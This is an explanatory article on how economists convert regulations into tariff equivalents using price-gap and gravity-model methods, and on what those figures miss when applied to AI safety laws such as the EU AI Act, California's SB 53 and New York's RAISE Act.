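# Tariff equivalents of regulatory divergence and what they miss about AI safety rules

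## What is a tariff equivalent, and why apply one to regulation?

A tariff equivalent is the percentage tariff that would have the same effect on price or trade as some other policy, such as a safety rule. Suppose a foreign company sells a software service for 100 a month. Its customers' government then requires suppliers to test such services before sale and keep records of the tests. The company passes on the expense by raising its price to 105. The rule has a tariff equivalent of 5 per cent, since a 5 per cent tariff would also have raised the price from 100 to 105. The arithmetic comes from UNCTAD's *Macro-analysis of the trade effects of non-tariff measures*, a chapter in a practical guide from the United Nations body for trade and development. Economists often call the result an ad valorem ("in proportion to value") equivalent.

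A tariff is a tax on goods that enter a country, usually a percentage of their value. A non-tariff measure is any other policy that can change the price or quantity of traded goods, whatever its purpose. *Non-Tariff Measures* (de Melo and Nicita, 2018) calls this official definition "largely uninformative" because most economic policies could affect trade in some way. It includes import quotas, patent laws and environmental standards. The definition also covers only goods, whereas AI reaches foreign customers mostly as a service over the internet. Applying the term "tariff equivalent" to an AI law therefore stretches it to trade that doesn't pass through customs.

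A tariff equivalent matches a regulation only in its effect on price or trade. Only foreign suppliers pay a tariff, and the government keeps the money, whereas a testing rule normally binds domestic suppliers too, and the money they spend on compliance goes to engineers and auditors. If home and foreign suppliers face the same added cost, customers have no new reason to switch between them, while much of a tariff's effect comes from making customers switch to home suppliers. De Melo and Nicita separate customs regulations, which open a gap between world and domestic prices, from regulations on products (such as car safety standards) and production methods. AI safety laws belong in the second group.

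### Why economists want one number

Governments restrict trade with measures in different units, such as tonnes under a quota, parts per million of a pesticide, or weeks of waiting for a licence. Converting each measure to a percentage of the price puts them all on a common scale. UNCTAD explains that economists can then, in principle, see which products and exporting countries bear the heaviest burden, and which importing countries impose it. They can also combine all of a country's restrictions into a trade restrictiveness index, the single tariff that would have the same effect on welfare. The common scale lets De Melo and Nicita compare non-tariff measures with tariffs, and they report that non-tariff measures restrict trade more, on average, in countries at every level of income.

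Economists estimate a tariff equivalent in one of two ways. They compare the product's domestic price with its world price (the price-gap method), or they estimate how much trade the measure has prevented, usually with a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the costs of trading between them. The second method needs an elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 1 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by 2 per cent, the demand elasticity is 2. The trade elasticity is the percentage fall in trade between two places caused by a 1 per cent rise in trade cost. If a rule has cut imports by 10 per cent and economists assume an elasticity of 2, they conclude that the rule works like a 5 per cent tariff.

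Much of the demand for tariff equivalents comes from simulations. Governments like to know what a trade agreement will do before they sign it, and economists estimate this with computable general equilibrium models, which link the sectors of an economy so that the accounts balance. These models can represent a tariff directly but have no obvious way to represent a requirement to keep test records, so the modeller enters the requirement as a tariff and then cuts it. UNCTAD urges caution because it is unclear which clause in a real agreement would correspond to a given cut. It makes an exception for mutual recognition, where each jurisdiction accepts products or tests that satisfy the other's rule, because the modeller can then set the tariff equivalent to zero. Even that is too simple, since technical rules also change how firms make their products, and a single percentage doesn't capture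 this.

Negotiators can also use the number. A minister who can put 5 per cent on another country's testing rule can ask for something worth 5 per cent in return, and can call the rule a tariff in disguise, as critics of the European Union's digital rules do. UNCTAD considers it "extremely delicate" to bargain this way. Halving a 10 per cent tariff means charging 5 per cent, but halving the tariff equivalent of a testing rule could mean requiring half as many tests, testing half the products, or keeping all the tests and accepting results from foreign laboratories. The last option might not reduce safety, but the others probably would.

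### What the word "barrier" runs together

Much writing on trade uses "non-tariff barrier" for any non-tariff measure. De Melo and Nicita use the term only for measures clearly meant to favour domestic suppliers over foreign ones, but they acknowledge that this line is very hard to draw in practice. Their example is Sweden's requirement that cars have headlight wipers. Foreign carmakers saw it as a way of raising their costs, while the Swedish regulator said it was for safety in snow. Both could be right, because the wipers can keep headlights clear in snow and still be a greater burden on manufacturers whose other markets have no snow.

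Calling such a rule a barrier obscures several distinctions, including the one between strictness and regulatory divergence. Strictness is how much a single jurisdiction's rule demands. Regulatory divergence is the difference between two jurisdictions' rules on the same matter, however strict either one is. If Sweden and Norway both required the same wiper, their rules would be strict but would not diverge. If Norway required a water jet instead, the rules might be equally strict, but the carmaker would have to build two versions of the car. Governments can therefore remove divergence without weakening any rule, for instance by both adopting the stricter one.

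Compliance cost is everything a supplier spends to meet a rule, whether or not the spending makes the product safer. Friction is the part that does not make the product safer, such as a crash test repeated in a second country or a second report in another format. The safety benefit is the harm the rule prevents, to buyers or anyone else. In the software service example, the tariff equivalent is 5 per cent whether the 5 consists of 4 for tests that catch real faults and 1 for duplicate paperwork, or 1 for tests and 4 for paperwork.

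A protectionist measure is a rule that shields domestic producers from foreign rivals. Lawyers and regulators use "protection" differently, which can cause confusion. UNCTAD's economists use "applied protection" to mean tariffs. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators promised to simplify their AI rules "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights", meaning the protection of people. A rule can protect both domestic producers and people, and it can also be expensive without protecting either.

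### What a rule does to supply and demand

The 5 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the rule changes the supplier's costs but not how many customers want the product at a given price. Suppose the company has 100 customers when it charges 100, and loses two for every increase of 1 in the price. At 105 it has 90 customers. A 5 per cent tariff would have the same effect, so the rule and the tariff match on price and quantity.

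Now suppose some people had avoided the service because they did not trust it, and the compulsory tests reassure them. The company's costs still rise by 5, but it now has more customers at any given price.

| | Price | Customers | Tariff equivalent judged by price | Tariff equivalent judged by quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 | none | none |
| Rule, buyers' trust unchanged | 105 | 90 | 5% | 5% |
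| Rule brings 10 more customers at any price | 105 | 100 | 5% | 0% |
| Rule brings 15 more customers at any price | 105 | 105 | 5% | −2.5% |

UNCTAD notes that price-based and quantity-based methods should normally give similar results, because prices and quantities are linked. In the table, they do so only when demand doesn't change. In the last row, trade grows as much as it would with a 2.5 per cent subsidy, although the company still spends 5 on compliance for every customer. The quantity-based figure is the extra cost of 5 minus the extra 7.5 that buyers will now pay for a service they trust. An economist who sees only the trade flows cannot separate the shift in supply from the shift in demand, which UNCTAD lists among the weaknesses of estimates from past trade.

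Rules can also raise trade by giving exporters information. Moenius (2004), summarised by UNCTAD, studied standards specific to the importing country across 12 developed countries and 471 product categories. These standards were associated with lower imports of food, drink, raw materials and fuels, but higher imports of chemicals, machinery and other manufactures. UNCTAD suggests that a written standard gives foreign manufacturers information about what buyers want, which is expensive to find out in trades where products vary a lot. The saving can outweigh the cost of adapting the product.

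UNCTAD's diagram, taken from Fugazza (2013), assumes that only the foreign version of a good carries a hazard. Once buyers take the hazard into account, they want less of the good at any price, so price and imports both fall. The government then makes foreign producers remove the hazard, which raises their costs and reduces supply, so the price rises and imports fall further. Imports end up lower than they were before buyers reacted to the hazard, but the price may be higher or lower. The tariff equivalent therefore depends on which earlier price the economist uses for comparison. The gap is larger if the final price is compared with the price just after buyers reacted than with the price before. The diagram also makes the rule look more restrictive by assuming that demand does not recover once the hazard is gone. If demand did recover, imports might too.

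Trust can offset cost only where the harm falls on the buyer. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to the sale, so the price does not reflect it. If the compulsory tests stop criminals from using the software to break into strangers' computers, the company's customers gain little and will not pay extra. Sales drop to 90, both methods give 5 per cent, and the rule is indistinguishable from a plain tariff however many break-ins it prevents. This matters for AI because some of the laws below concern disasters whose victims would mostly be bystanders.

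### Three AI laws

The European Union's AI Act binds suppliers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Commission describes the Act's rules as graded by risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit, must assess and reduce risks, keep logs and documentation, and provide for human oversight. Suppliers of general-purpose models must meet transparency and copyright requirements, and must also assess and mitigate risks if the model could cause large-scale harm.

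Only part of the EU AI Act applies so far. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and enforcement of both began on 2 August 2026. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules will apply to hiring, education, policing and similar uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

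Legislators set those last two dates in July 2026, replacing earlier ones, partly because the technical standards that tell suppliers how to comply were late, which had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. A supplier that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out its own proof of compliance, and at least some of the expense of doing so is friction.

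California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion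 of property damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, from the New York State Senate, has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same definition of catastrophic risk. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Large developers must publish a framework and model reports much like California's, but have less time to report incidents. They must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The two states' rules are similarly strict and diverge little, but a large developer that does business in both will answer to an emergency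 office in California and a financial regulator in New York.

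## How does the price-gap method produce a number?

Economists who use the price-gap method take the difference between a product's domestic and world prices, subtract the parts that they can explain, such as the tariff and the freight, and attribute the rest to regulation. UNCTAD gives the formula as:

tariff equivalent = (domestic price ÷ world price) − (1 + tariff + other costs)

The domestic price is the product's price inside the importing country, excluding the retailer's margin. The world price is its price on the international market, excluding the margins of producers and exporters. The tariff and the other costs, mainly transport and insurance, are expressed as fractions of the world price. Ideally, economists would compare the domestic price with what it would be without the rule. They can rarely observe that price, so they instead use the world price, the price at the border,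 or the price of a similar product that the rule doesn't cover.

Suppose a product sells for 130 in the importing country and 100 on the world market, a gap of 30 per cent. The tariff accounts for 5 percentage points of that gap, and transport and insurance account for 10. The remaining 15 points give the country's rules a tariff equivalent of 15 per cent.

Now suppose the version sold in the importing country is safer, and its safety features account for 9 of the 130. Without them it would cost 121, and the formula gives 1.21 − 1.15 = 6 per cent. The prices, tariff and freight are the same as before, and the economist has changed only the assumption about what the extra money buys. The result also depends on which price the economist adjusts. If the economist instead raises the world price to 109, the estimated price of the safer version on the world market, the formula gives about 4 per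 cent.

Some economists compound the percentages instead of adding them as UNCTAD's formula does. Ferrantino (2006), in *Quantifying the Trade and Economic Effects of Non-Tariff Measures*, a review for the OECD, describes a study of Syria by Chemingui and Dessus (2004) that took the price of imports including freight, then applied the tariff, then the tariff equivalent. In the example above, freight brings the price to 110 and the tariff brings it to 115.5. The domestic price of 130 is about 13 per cent higher than that, so the tariff equivalent is about 13 per cent instead of 15.

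### Collecting the costs by hand

Economists can gather every cost for a few products along their supply chains, which Ferrantino calls the "handicraft" method. They record the cost of making each product and its price at each later stage: leaving the factory, aboard a ship, on arrival, after customs, at wholesale and at retail. Most of these steps add costs that would exist without any regulation. Ferrantino cites Barbie dolls made in China, which cost about $1 in labour and materials, left Hong Kong at about $2 and sold for an average of $10 in the United States. Most of the remaining $8 went to transport, wholesaling and retailing in the United States, so comparing the shop price with the factory cost would show almost nothing about regulation.

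Huang and colleagues (2005) applied the price-gap method to Chinese farm products, and Ferrantino reproduces their figures for 2001. Maize cost 22 per cent more inside China than at the border. The tariff accounted for 1 point of that gap and value-added tax for 13, which left a tariff equivalent of 8 per cent for non-tariff barriers. The gap for milk was 67 per cent, but the tariff (50 points) and value-added tax (17) accounted for all of it, so the tariff equivalent was zero.

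The residual covers every rule that affects the product, and economists often can't divide it among them. Ferrantino points to a study of one country's cement market, where port practices, government purchasing, private boycotts and weak competition policy together kept imports out. Ending any one of these might have let in no cement, so the tariff equivalent of a single rule could be zero even though the combined figure was large.

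Collecting prices by hand takes too much work to cover many countries, so Bradford (2005) estimated producer prices in nine rich countries by subtracting average wholesale and retail margins from retail prices. He then added the cost of exporting, and used the cheapest country's price plus freight as the world price. Ferrantino compares the results with those of the US International Trade Commission, which studied American import restrictions individually. The Commission estimated that US sugar quotas were equivalent to a 107 per cent tariff, while Bradford's method gave US sugar a tariff equivalent of zero. Bradford's method also gave petroleum and coal products in the United Kingdom a tariff equivalent of about 350 per cent, and Ferrantino suspects that the margins had not captured all the taxes on fuel.

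### Estimating many products at once

Economists can instead use regression, a statistical technique that estimates how one quantity varies with several others. They collect prices for many products in many countries, record which kinds of rule apply to which products, and estimate how much more a product costs where a rule exists.

Cadot and Gourdon (2012), in *Assessing the price-raising effect of non-tariff measures in Africa*, did this with World Bank price data for 42 consumer products in 30 countries, which makes 1,260 observations. The *Journal of African Economies* published the final version in 2014. They assumed that a product's price in a country is its world price, multiplied by a factor for the country's cost of living, by the tariff and by the cost of each kind of rule. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

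ln(price) = product effect + country effect + β × ln(1 + tariff) + α × (1 if the rule exists, 0 if not) + error

The product effect stands in for the world price, so the economists don't need to observe that price. The country effect captures whatever makes everything more expensive in one country than in another. Each of the five kinds of measure in the study has its own α, and its tariff equivalent is e<sup>α</sup> − 1. For food safety and animal and plant health measures in sub-Saharan Africa, α was 0.129, which gives a tariff equivalent of 14 per cent.

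The same measures raised prices by 22 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific, but had no detectable effect in Latin America, South Asia, or the Middle East and North Africa. The tariff equivalent also fell with income, from 13 per cent at $1,000 per head to about zero at $10,000. Cadot and Gourdon suggest that poorer countries may administer their rules badly or restrictively. Their examples look like friction. Tanzania, for instance, made traders test all food imports and exports for radiation, at an agency that could handle only 10 to 15 samples a day. In the regression, however, that requirement and a useful test for toxins would both enter as a 1.

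If importers passed the whole tariff on to buyers, β would be 1. The estimate was 0.006, so a 10 per cent tariff went with a price rise of less than 0.1 per cent. In these data, a real 14 per cent tariff would have had no detectable effect on food prices, so "equivalent to a 14 per cent tariff" is an odd description of the food rules. The price data may be too rough to show the effect of a tariff, in which case the estimate for the rules is also doubtful. Or sellers may absorb tariffs, in which case they may also absorb part of the cost of the rules, and 14 per cent would be too low.

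The study also gives figures for individual products, which look more precise than they are. In Kenya, food safety rules had a tariff equivalent of 42.1 per cent for rice, bread, poultry, cheese, beer and several other products. The figures match because Cadot and Gourdon estimated a single effect for the whole country and multiplied it by the share of each product category that the rules covered. From these figures and a survey of household spending, they calculated that the rules raised the cost of living by 9 per cent for poor Kenyan households. They say that a proper cost-benefit analysis would also count the harm that the rules prevent, but their study does not do this.

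In *New Price-based Bilateral Ad-valorem Equivalent Estimates of Non-tariff Measures*, Kravchenko, Strutt and colleagues (2022) work with much finer categories, the six-digit codes that customs authorities use worldwide, one of which covers locks for motor vehicles. The same importer can have a different tariff equivalent for each country it buys from. They then average the results into the broader sectors of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), whose model economists use to simulate trade agreements. Because the estimates are already percentages of price, they can go into that model without an elasticity to convert them. An earlier conference paper, *New global estimates of bilateral AVEs of NTMs*, applied the approach to harmonisation (countries adopting the same rule) in Asia and the Pacific.

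Kravchenko and colleagues count how many measures apply to a product, whereas Cadot and Gourdon's main estimates record only whether any measure of a given kind exists. Counting uses more information, but it gives three light requirements more weight than a single demanding one. Cadot and Gourdon got weaker results when they tried counts, and they suggest that extra measures of the same kind add little burden because the same agency handles them with similar paperwork. Kravchenko and colleagues also weight products by how much countries trade them. A product therefore gets little weight if a rule stops most of its trade, so the average understates the effect of the strictest rules.

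### What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

In *How Much Do Non-Tariff Measures Cost?*, a survey by economists at the US International Trade Commission, Abbyad and Herman (2017) say that price-gap methods need few assumptions, but that their use is limited because price data are scarce. In *Estimating non-tariff measures (NTMs)*, a working paper from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, Carr, Clarke and colleagues (2025) object that sellers may not pass costs on to buyers and that the price data contain errors.

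The price gap is a poor measure of compliance cost when suppliers pass only part of that cost on to buyers. If a rule adds 15 to a supplier's cost on a product priced at 100, and competition lets it raise the price by only 9, the method gives 9 per cent. Cadot and Gourdon acknowledge that they cannot separate the cost from the share passed on to buyers, because they observe only prices. A 20 per cent effect could come from a 20 per cent cost passed on in full or a 40 per cent cost passed on by half. This matters for AI services because a supplier that charges one price worldwide would leave no gap.

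Economists also have to account for every other reason prices differ, and they rarely can. Hassink and Schettkat (2001), whose work Ferrantino summarises, compared the prices of 220 identical IKEA products in ten European Union countries that had supposedly removed all formal trade barriers between them. Many prices were still more than 25 per cent away from the average. Wages, taxes and IKEA's pricing strategy explained part of the variation, but much of it remained unexplained. Attributing that remainder to regulation would have implied large trade barriers inside a single market.

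The price data also cause problems. Retail prices are the easiest to find, but they include shop rents and wages, which are higher in rich countries. They also don't exist for goods that only businesses buy. A team at the US International Trade Commission (Andriamananjara and colleagues, 2004) used retail prices from 115 cities and adjusted for local costs using the wages of cleaners and the rent of a one-bedroom flat. Ferrantino notes that the team based its entire "metal products" category on the prices of Teflon frying pans and razor blades.

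The method works best when the importing country is too small to affect the world price. If the rule reduces demand in a very large market, the world price of the product in the earlier example, which costs 130 at home and 100 abroad, might fall to 95. The formula would then give 22 per cent instead of 15, although buyers in that market still pay 130. The error can also go the other way. Exporters may decide that making two versions is too expensive, and sell the compliant one everywhere. If that raised the world price to 113, the formula would give zero, even though buyers in every country were paying for the rule.

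### Correcting for quality

The fall from 15 to 6 per cent in the first example came from one assumption about quality. Ferrantino notes that economists commonly assume the domestic and imported versions are perfect substitutes, and so should sell for the same price if nothing impeded trade. That assumption is likely to be wrong when a rule is meant to make products safer.

Breaux and colleagues (2014) tried to correct for this. According to UNCTAD, they collected prices by hand, adjusted for quality differences between domestic and foreign products, and accounted for extreme values, which earlier studies had not done. They still found that non-tariff measures raised import prices. But they had trouble explaining why the effects varied so much between countries and sectors, so it was still not entirely clear what the remaining gap contained.

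Another approach, hedonic pricing, estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. Goldberg and Verboven (2001), also in Ferrantino's review, used it to compare prices for about 150 types of car in five European countries. If some cars have airbags and others don't, economists can use the difference in their prices to estimate the value of airbags and subtract it from the price gap. This works less well for safety rules. Once a government makes a feature compulsory, every car on that market has it, so there are no cars without it to compare. Economists using this method would also count a feature that protects pedestrians as almost pure cost, because car buyers pay little for it.

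The price-gap method can also be used without assuming perfect substitutes. *Agricultural Trade Costs* (2021) describes how Yue, Beghin and Jensen (2006), and later Liu and Yue (2013), did this with a standard model of how buyers divide their spending between similar products. The model needs an elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of purchases changes when the relative price changes by 1 per cent.

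The choice of elasticity can change the result a great deal. Suppose the home version of the product costs 130 and outsells the import four to one. Economists cannot observe what the import costs once it meets the rule, so they infer its price from its low sales. If buyers see the two versions as identical, both must cost 130, and the tariff equivalent is 15 per cent as before. If the elasticity is 10, the import must cost about 149 to sell so little, which gives 34 per cent. If the elasticity is 4, it must cost about 184, which gives 69 per cent. All three figures assume that buyers would like the two versions equally at the same price. If buyers prefer the home version, that preference may explain the low sales, and the estimate could return to 15 per cent or fall below it.

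### Why economists throw away negative gaps

Sometimes the formula or the regression gives a negative number, which implies that a rule made a product cheaper. In Cadot and Gourdon's study, quotas appeared to lower prices by 14 per cent in South Asia and 12 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific. A quota limits supply, so it should not lower prices, and Cadot and Gourdon warn that they had few quotas to study.

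UNCTAD explains that economists often regard negative estimates for technical and food safety rules as meaningless, and either drop them or set them to zero. A rule could plausibly raise imports by reassuring buyers, but it is harder to see how it would lower the price. However, random error produces both positive and negative estimates, so adjusting only the negative ones biases the average upward. Suppose a rule has no effect on price, and the estimates for five products are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 per cent. Their average is correctly zero. Setting the negative estimates to zero raises the average to 3 per cent, and dropping them raises it to 5 per cent. This bias grows with the amount of error in the data.

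In a later study that UNCTAD describes, Cadot and Gourdon (2016) discarded the negative estimates, 15 per cent of the total, which raises the average. They also set statistically insignificant estimates to zero and capped the largest at 100 per cent, which lowers it. UNCTAD cautions that the results may be sensitive to these choices, and it is hard to tell which way the combined bias runs. Bradford's method is more clearly biased upward, because his formula has a floor at zero and no matching cap.

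Some negative gaps may also be real. If a safety standard makes rival products easier to compare, buyers can shop around and sellers may have to cut their prices. UNCTAD leaves open whether economists should expect a negative gap when a rule is not protectionist. If they should, discarding negative estimates excludes some of the rules that helped buyers most.

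## How does a gravity model produce a number?

Economists who lack usable prices can estimate a rule's tariff equivalent from the trade it has prevented. Customs authorities record trade for thousands of products, so economists can use this approach far more widely than the price-gap method. They usually estimate the prevented trade with a gravity model, so called because its simplest form resembles Newton's law of gravitation. UNCTAD ranks the gravity model among the most robust empirical relationships in economics.

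### From size and distance to relative cost

In its simplest form, the model multiplies the sizes of two economies and divides by the distance between them:

trade = constant × exporter's income × importer's income ÷ distance

If the importer's economy doubles, its imports from every partner double. If one partner is twice as far away as another of the same size, it sells half as much. In practice economists estimate these proportions from data. Huot and Kakinaka found that Cambodia's trade fell by 0.9 to 1.4 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of distance (cited in Keo, Li and Younis, 2025, *Measuring trade costs and analyzing the determinants of trade growth*). Economists also add other things that affect trade between two countries, such as a shared border or language. They need to include tariffs too. UNCTAD warns that several studies left them out, and so could not separate the effect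 of other measures from that of tariffs.

The simple model leaves out the buyers' alternatives. Suppose a company in country A pays 10 per cent extra to reach customers in country B. It is at no disadvantage if every other supplier to B, including those in B itself, also pays 10 per cent extra, but it will lose many customers if the others pay nothing extra. The simple model predicts the same trade in both cases.

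Anderson and van Wincoop (2003) corrected this by making trade depend on the cost between two countries relative to what each pays to trade with everyone. In words, the equation that Keo and colleagues take from them is:

exports from A to B = (A's income × B's income ÷ world income) × (cost between A and B ÷ (A's average cost × B's average cost))<sup>1 − σ</sup>

A cost of 1.10 means trade between A and B adds 10 per cent to the price. The first bracket is what A would sell to B if trade cost nothing. In that case, if A produced a tenth of the world's output, it would receive a tenth of B's spending. The model averages A's trade costs across all its markets and B's across all its suppliers. Anderson and van Wincoop call these averages "multilateral resistance".

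The symbol σ stands for the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. If σ is 6, the exponent is −5. A 10 per cent rise in the cost between A and B would then cut A's exports to B by 38 per cent, provided the averages stayed the same. If the product of the two averages also rose by 10 per cent, exports would not change. Head and Mayer (2021), in the online appendix to *The United States of Europe*, note that the trade elasticity in two standard trade models is σ − 1, which is 5 here. Economists call both quantities elasticities, so it is easy to put the wrong one into a formula.

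### What the fixed effects absorb

Nobody can observe a country's average cost of trading with everyone, so economists use fixed effects, which are separate constants that the regression estimates for each country or pair of countries. Cadot and Gourdon's product and country effects served the same purpose for prices. Carr and colleagues, who set out to apply current best practice to individual sectors, use four sets of fixed effects.

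| Fixed effect | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Each exporter in each year | The size of its industry, its prices and range of products, and its average cost of reaching all markets |
| Each importer in each year | The size of its demand, its price level, and its average cost of buying from all suppliers |
| Each pair of countries | Distance, language, colonial history and anything else that stays constant over the period |
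| International trade in each year | Any worldwide change in cross-border trade relative to domestic sales |

The importer effect is a serious problem for anyone studying safety rules, because most of these rules apply to all foreign suppliers alike. The EU AI Act, for example, imposes the same requirements on American and Japanese developers. If it cut every foreign supplier's sales by a tenth, the importer effect would absorb the fall, and none of it would show up in the regression as an effect of the Act. In Head and Mayer's algebra, the importer effect also absorbs the EU's common external tariff and its non-tariff barriers against outsiders.

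Economists can avoid the problem by studying policies that treat partners differently, such as the trade agreements in Carr and colleagues' work. They can also add domestic sales to the data and estimate whether a rule cut imports by more than it cut domestic suppliers' sales. Both methods measure a difference in treatment, so they miss any cost the rule imposes equally on everyone.

Economists used to estimate gravity models by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. Zero has no logarithm, so they had to drop or alter every case where two countries traded nothing. Those may include some where a rule had stopped trade altogether.

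Logarithms also create a bias when some trade flows vary more than others. Suppose one pair of countries trades 100 every year, while another alternates between 50 and 150. Both average 100, but the average of the logarithms for the second pair corresponds to trade of only 87, so the regression would estimate less trade for that pair even though its average is the same. Poisson estimation avoids both problems because it fits the trade figures themselves instead of their logarithms. Statisticians devised it for counts, such as accidents in a year, but it works for any quantity that cannot be negative. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2006) made the case for using it in gravity models, and Carr and colleagues treat it as best practice.

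### Converting a coefficient into a tariff

Suppose a testing rule applies to some exporters and not others. An economist adds a variable to the model that equals 1 where the rule applies and 0 where it doesn't, and the regression gives it a coefficient of −0.5. The rule therefore multiplies trade by e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent.

The economist then looks for the tariff that would have had the same effect. If the trade elasticity is 5, a tariff of 10.5 per cent would multiply trade by 1.105<sup>−5</sup>, which is also 0.61. The general formula, which Carr and colleagues use, is:

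tariff equivalent = e<sup>−coefficient ÷ elasticity</sup> − 1

An elasticity of 3 gives 18.1 per cent, and an elasticity of 8 gives 6.4 per cent. The less buyers respond to price, the larger the cost needed to explain the same fall in trade. The evidence about the rule is the same in all three cases, so the nearly threefold range comes entirely from the elasticity.

Kee, Nicita and Olarreaga (2009), in *Estimating Trade Restrictiveness Indices*, used a different formula:

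tariff equivalent = (e<sup>coefficient</sup> − 1) ÷ import demand elasticity

With a coefficient of −0.5 and an elasticity of −5, this gives 7.9 per cent instead of 10.5. (Economists write the import demand elasticity as a negative number, since imports fall as prices rise.)

The import demand elasticity measures how far a country's total imports of a product fall when all of them become 1 per cent more expensive, while the trade elasticity measures how far one exporter's sales fall when only its own cost rises. When one exporter becomes more expensive, buyers can switch to other exporters or to home producers, but when all imports do, they can only switch to home producers or go without. The import demand elasticity should therefore normally be smaller in size, and using a trade elasticity in its place gives too low a tariff equivalent. With an import demand elasticity of −2, the same coefficient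 gives a tariff equivalent of 19.7 per cent.

The formulas would still give different results if the elasticities were identical. Kee and colleagues divide the percentage fall in imports by the elasticity, which is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. If the elasticity were −5, their formula would equate a rule that stopped all imports with a 20 per cent tariff, whereas the other formula has no upper limit.

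Economists often estimate trade elasticities from tariffs, which can also lead to error. Trade statistics usually value goods before the tariff but include what the exporter spent on complying with rules. Head and Mayer show that recorded trade therefore responds more strongly to a tariff than to a rule that adds the same cost. If the elasticity is 5 for the rule, it is 6 for the tariff. Applying the tariff elasticity of 6 unchanged to the testing rule would give 8.7 per cent instead of 10.5.

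UNCTAD notes that trade data often record value instead of quantity. In the software example from the first section, the price rose from 100 to 105 and the number of customers fell from 100 to 90. The quantity fell by 10 per cent, but the value of sales fell by only 5.5 per cent. With an elasticity of −2, the fall in quantity gives the right tariff equivalent of 5 per cent, while the fall in value gives about 2.8 per cent.

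### The estimates of Kee, Nicita and Olarreaga

Kee and colleagues' model covered 78 countries and 4,575 products. Abbyad and Herman explain that it resembles a gravity model but predicts each country's total imports of a product, not its imports from each partner. For every product, Kee and colleagues related imports to the size of the importing economy; its land, capital and labour relative to that size; its tariff; its farm subsidies; and whether it had at least one non-tariff measure on the product.

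They found that non-tariff measures were equivalent to an average tariff of 12 per cent, or 10 per cent when products are weighted by their imports. These averages count products with no measure as zero. Among product lines with a measure, the averages were 45 per cent and 32 per cent, respectively. The unweighted averages of 12 and 45 per cent imply that about a quarter of product lines had a measure. Country averages ranged from 0 to 51 per cent, with no clear link to income per head. For 55 per cent of the product lines with a measure, its tariff equivalent was higher than the actual tariff.

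Kee and colleagues' figure for any single rule rests on less evidence than it seems to. Each country supplies only one observation per product, so the separate effect of Brazil's tyre rules, for example, can't be estimated from the data. Kee and colleagues let the effect of a measure vary with the importing country's size, land, capital and labour. Their figure for Brazil is therefore a prediction based on tyre imports in all the countries, adjusted for Brazil's type of economy. Like Cadot and Gourdon's main regression, theirs uses only whether a measure exists, so two countries with similar economies would get similar tariff equivalents even if one demanded far more of tyre makers.

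Kee and colleagues also set up their regression so that it could never estimate that a measure increased trade. They replaced the coefficient with minus the exponential of another number, which is always negative. If a safety standard had doubled a product's imports, the closest possible estimate would be a reduction of almost zero. Abbyad and Herman explain that the restriction is used because theory predicts a negative effect. UNCTAD regards it as the main limitation of the method, since some rules increase demand. Economists who later removed the restriction found many rules that seemed to raise trade.

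### Newer figures from the same method

Kee and Nicita (2022) extended the method to trade between pairs of countries. They let the effect of a measure depend on the importer's and the exporter's shares of world trade, so two exporters can have different tariff equivalents under the same rule. They also estimated from the same data how imports respond to tariffs, and divided the effect of the measure by the effect of a tariff, so they didn't need to borrow an elasticity from another study.

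UNCTAD's *GTAP 11 satellite Data Base on Ad-Valorem Equivalents of Border Non-Tariff Measures* applies this method but reintroduces outside elasticities, dividing the estimated coefficients by the import demand elasticities in the GTAP model. This lets economists use the results consistently in simulations. A coefficient of −0.5 and an elasticity of −5 would give a tariff equivalent of 10 per cent. The database's simple average is 8.1 per cent, and its trade-weighted average is 4.7 per cent. Cereals other than rice and wheat have a simple average of 42.5 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for computers and electronics.

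The database covers only border measures, such as quotas, licences and inspections. It omits rules on products and production methods, so it would omit AI safety laws. Nicita (2025) introduces the database in a working paper and simulates a cut in the cost of border measures, but cautions that the simulations do not correspond directly to specific policies.

The World Bank working paper *It's Not (Just) the Tariffs* (Taglioni and Kee, 2025) also uses Kee and Nicita's method for border measures, but its figures are much lower.

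| Importer | Taglioni and Kee, simple average | Taglioni and Kee, import-weighted | UNCTAD database, simple average | UNCTAD database, trade-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 1.1% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| European Union | 1.3% | 1.1% | 10.0% (with UK) | 3.8% (with UK) |

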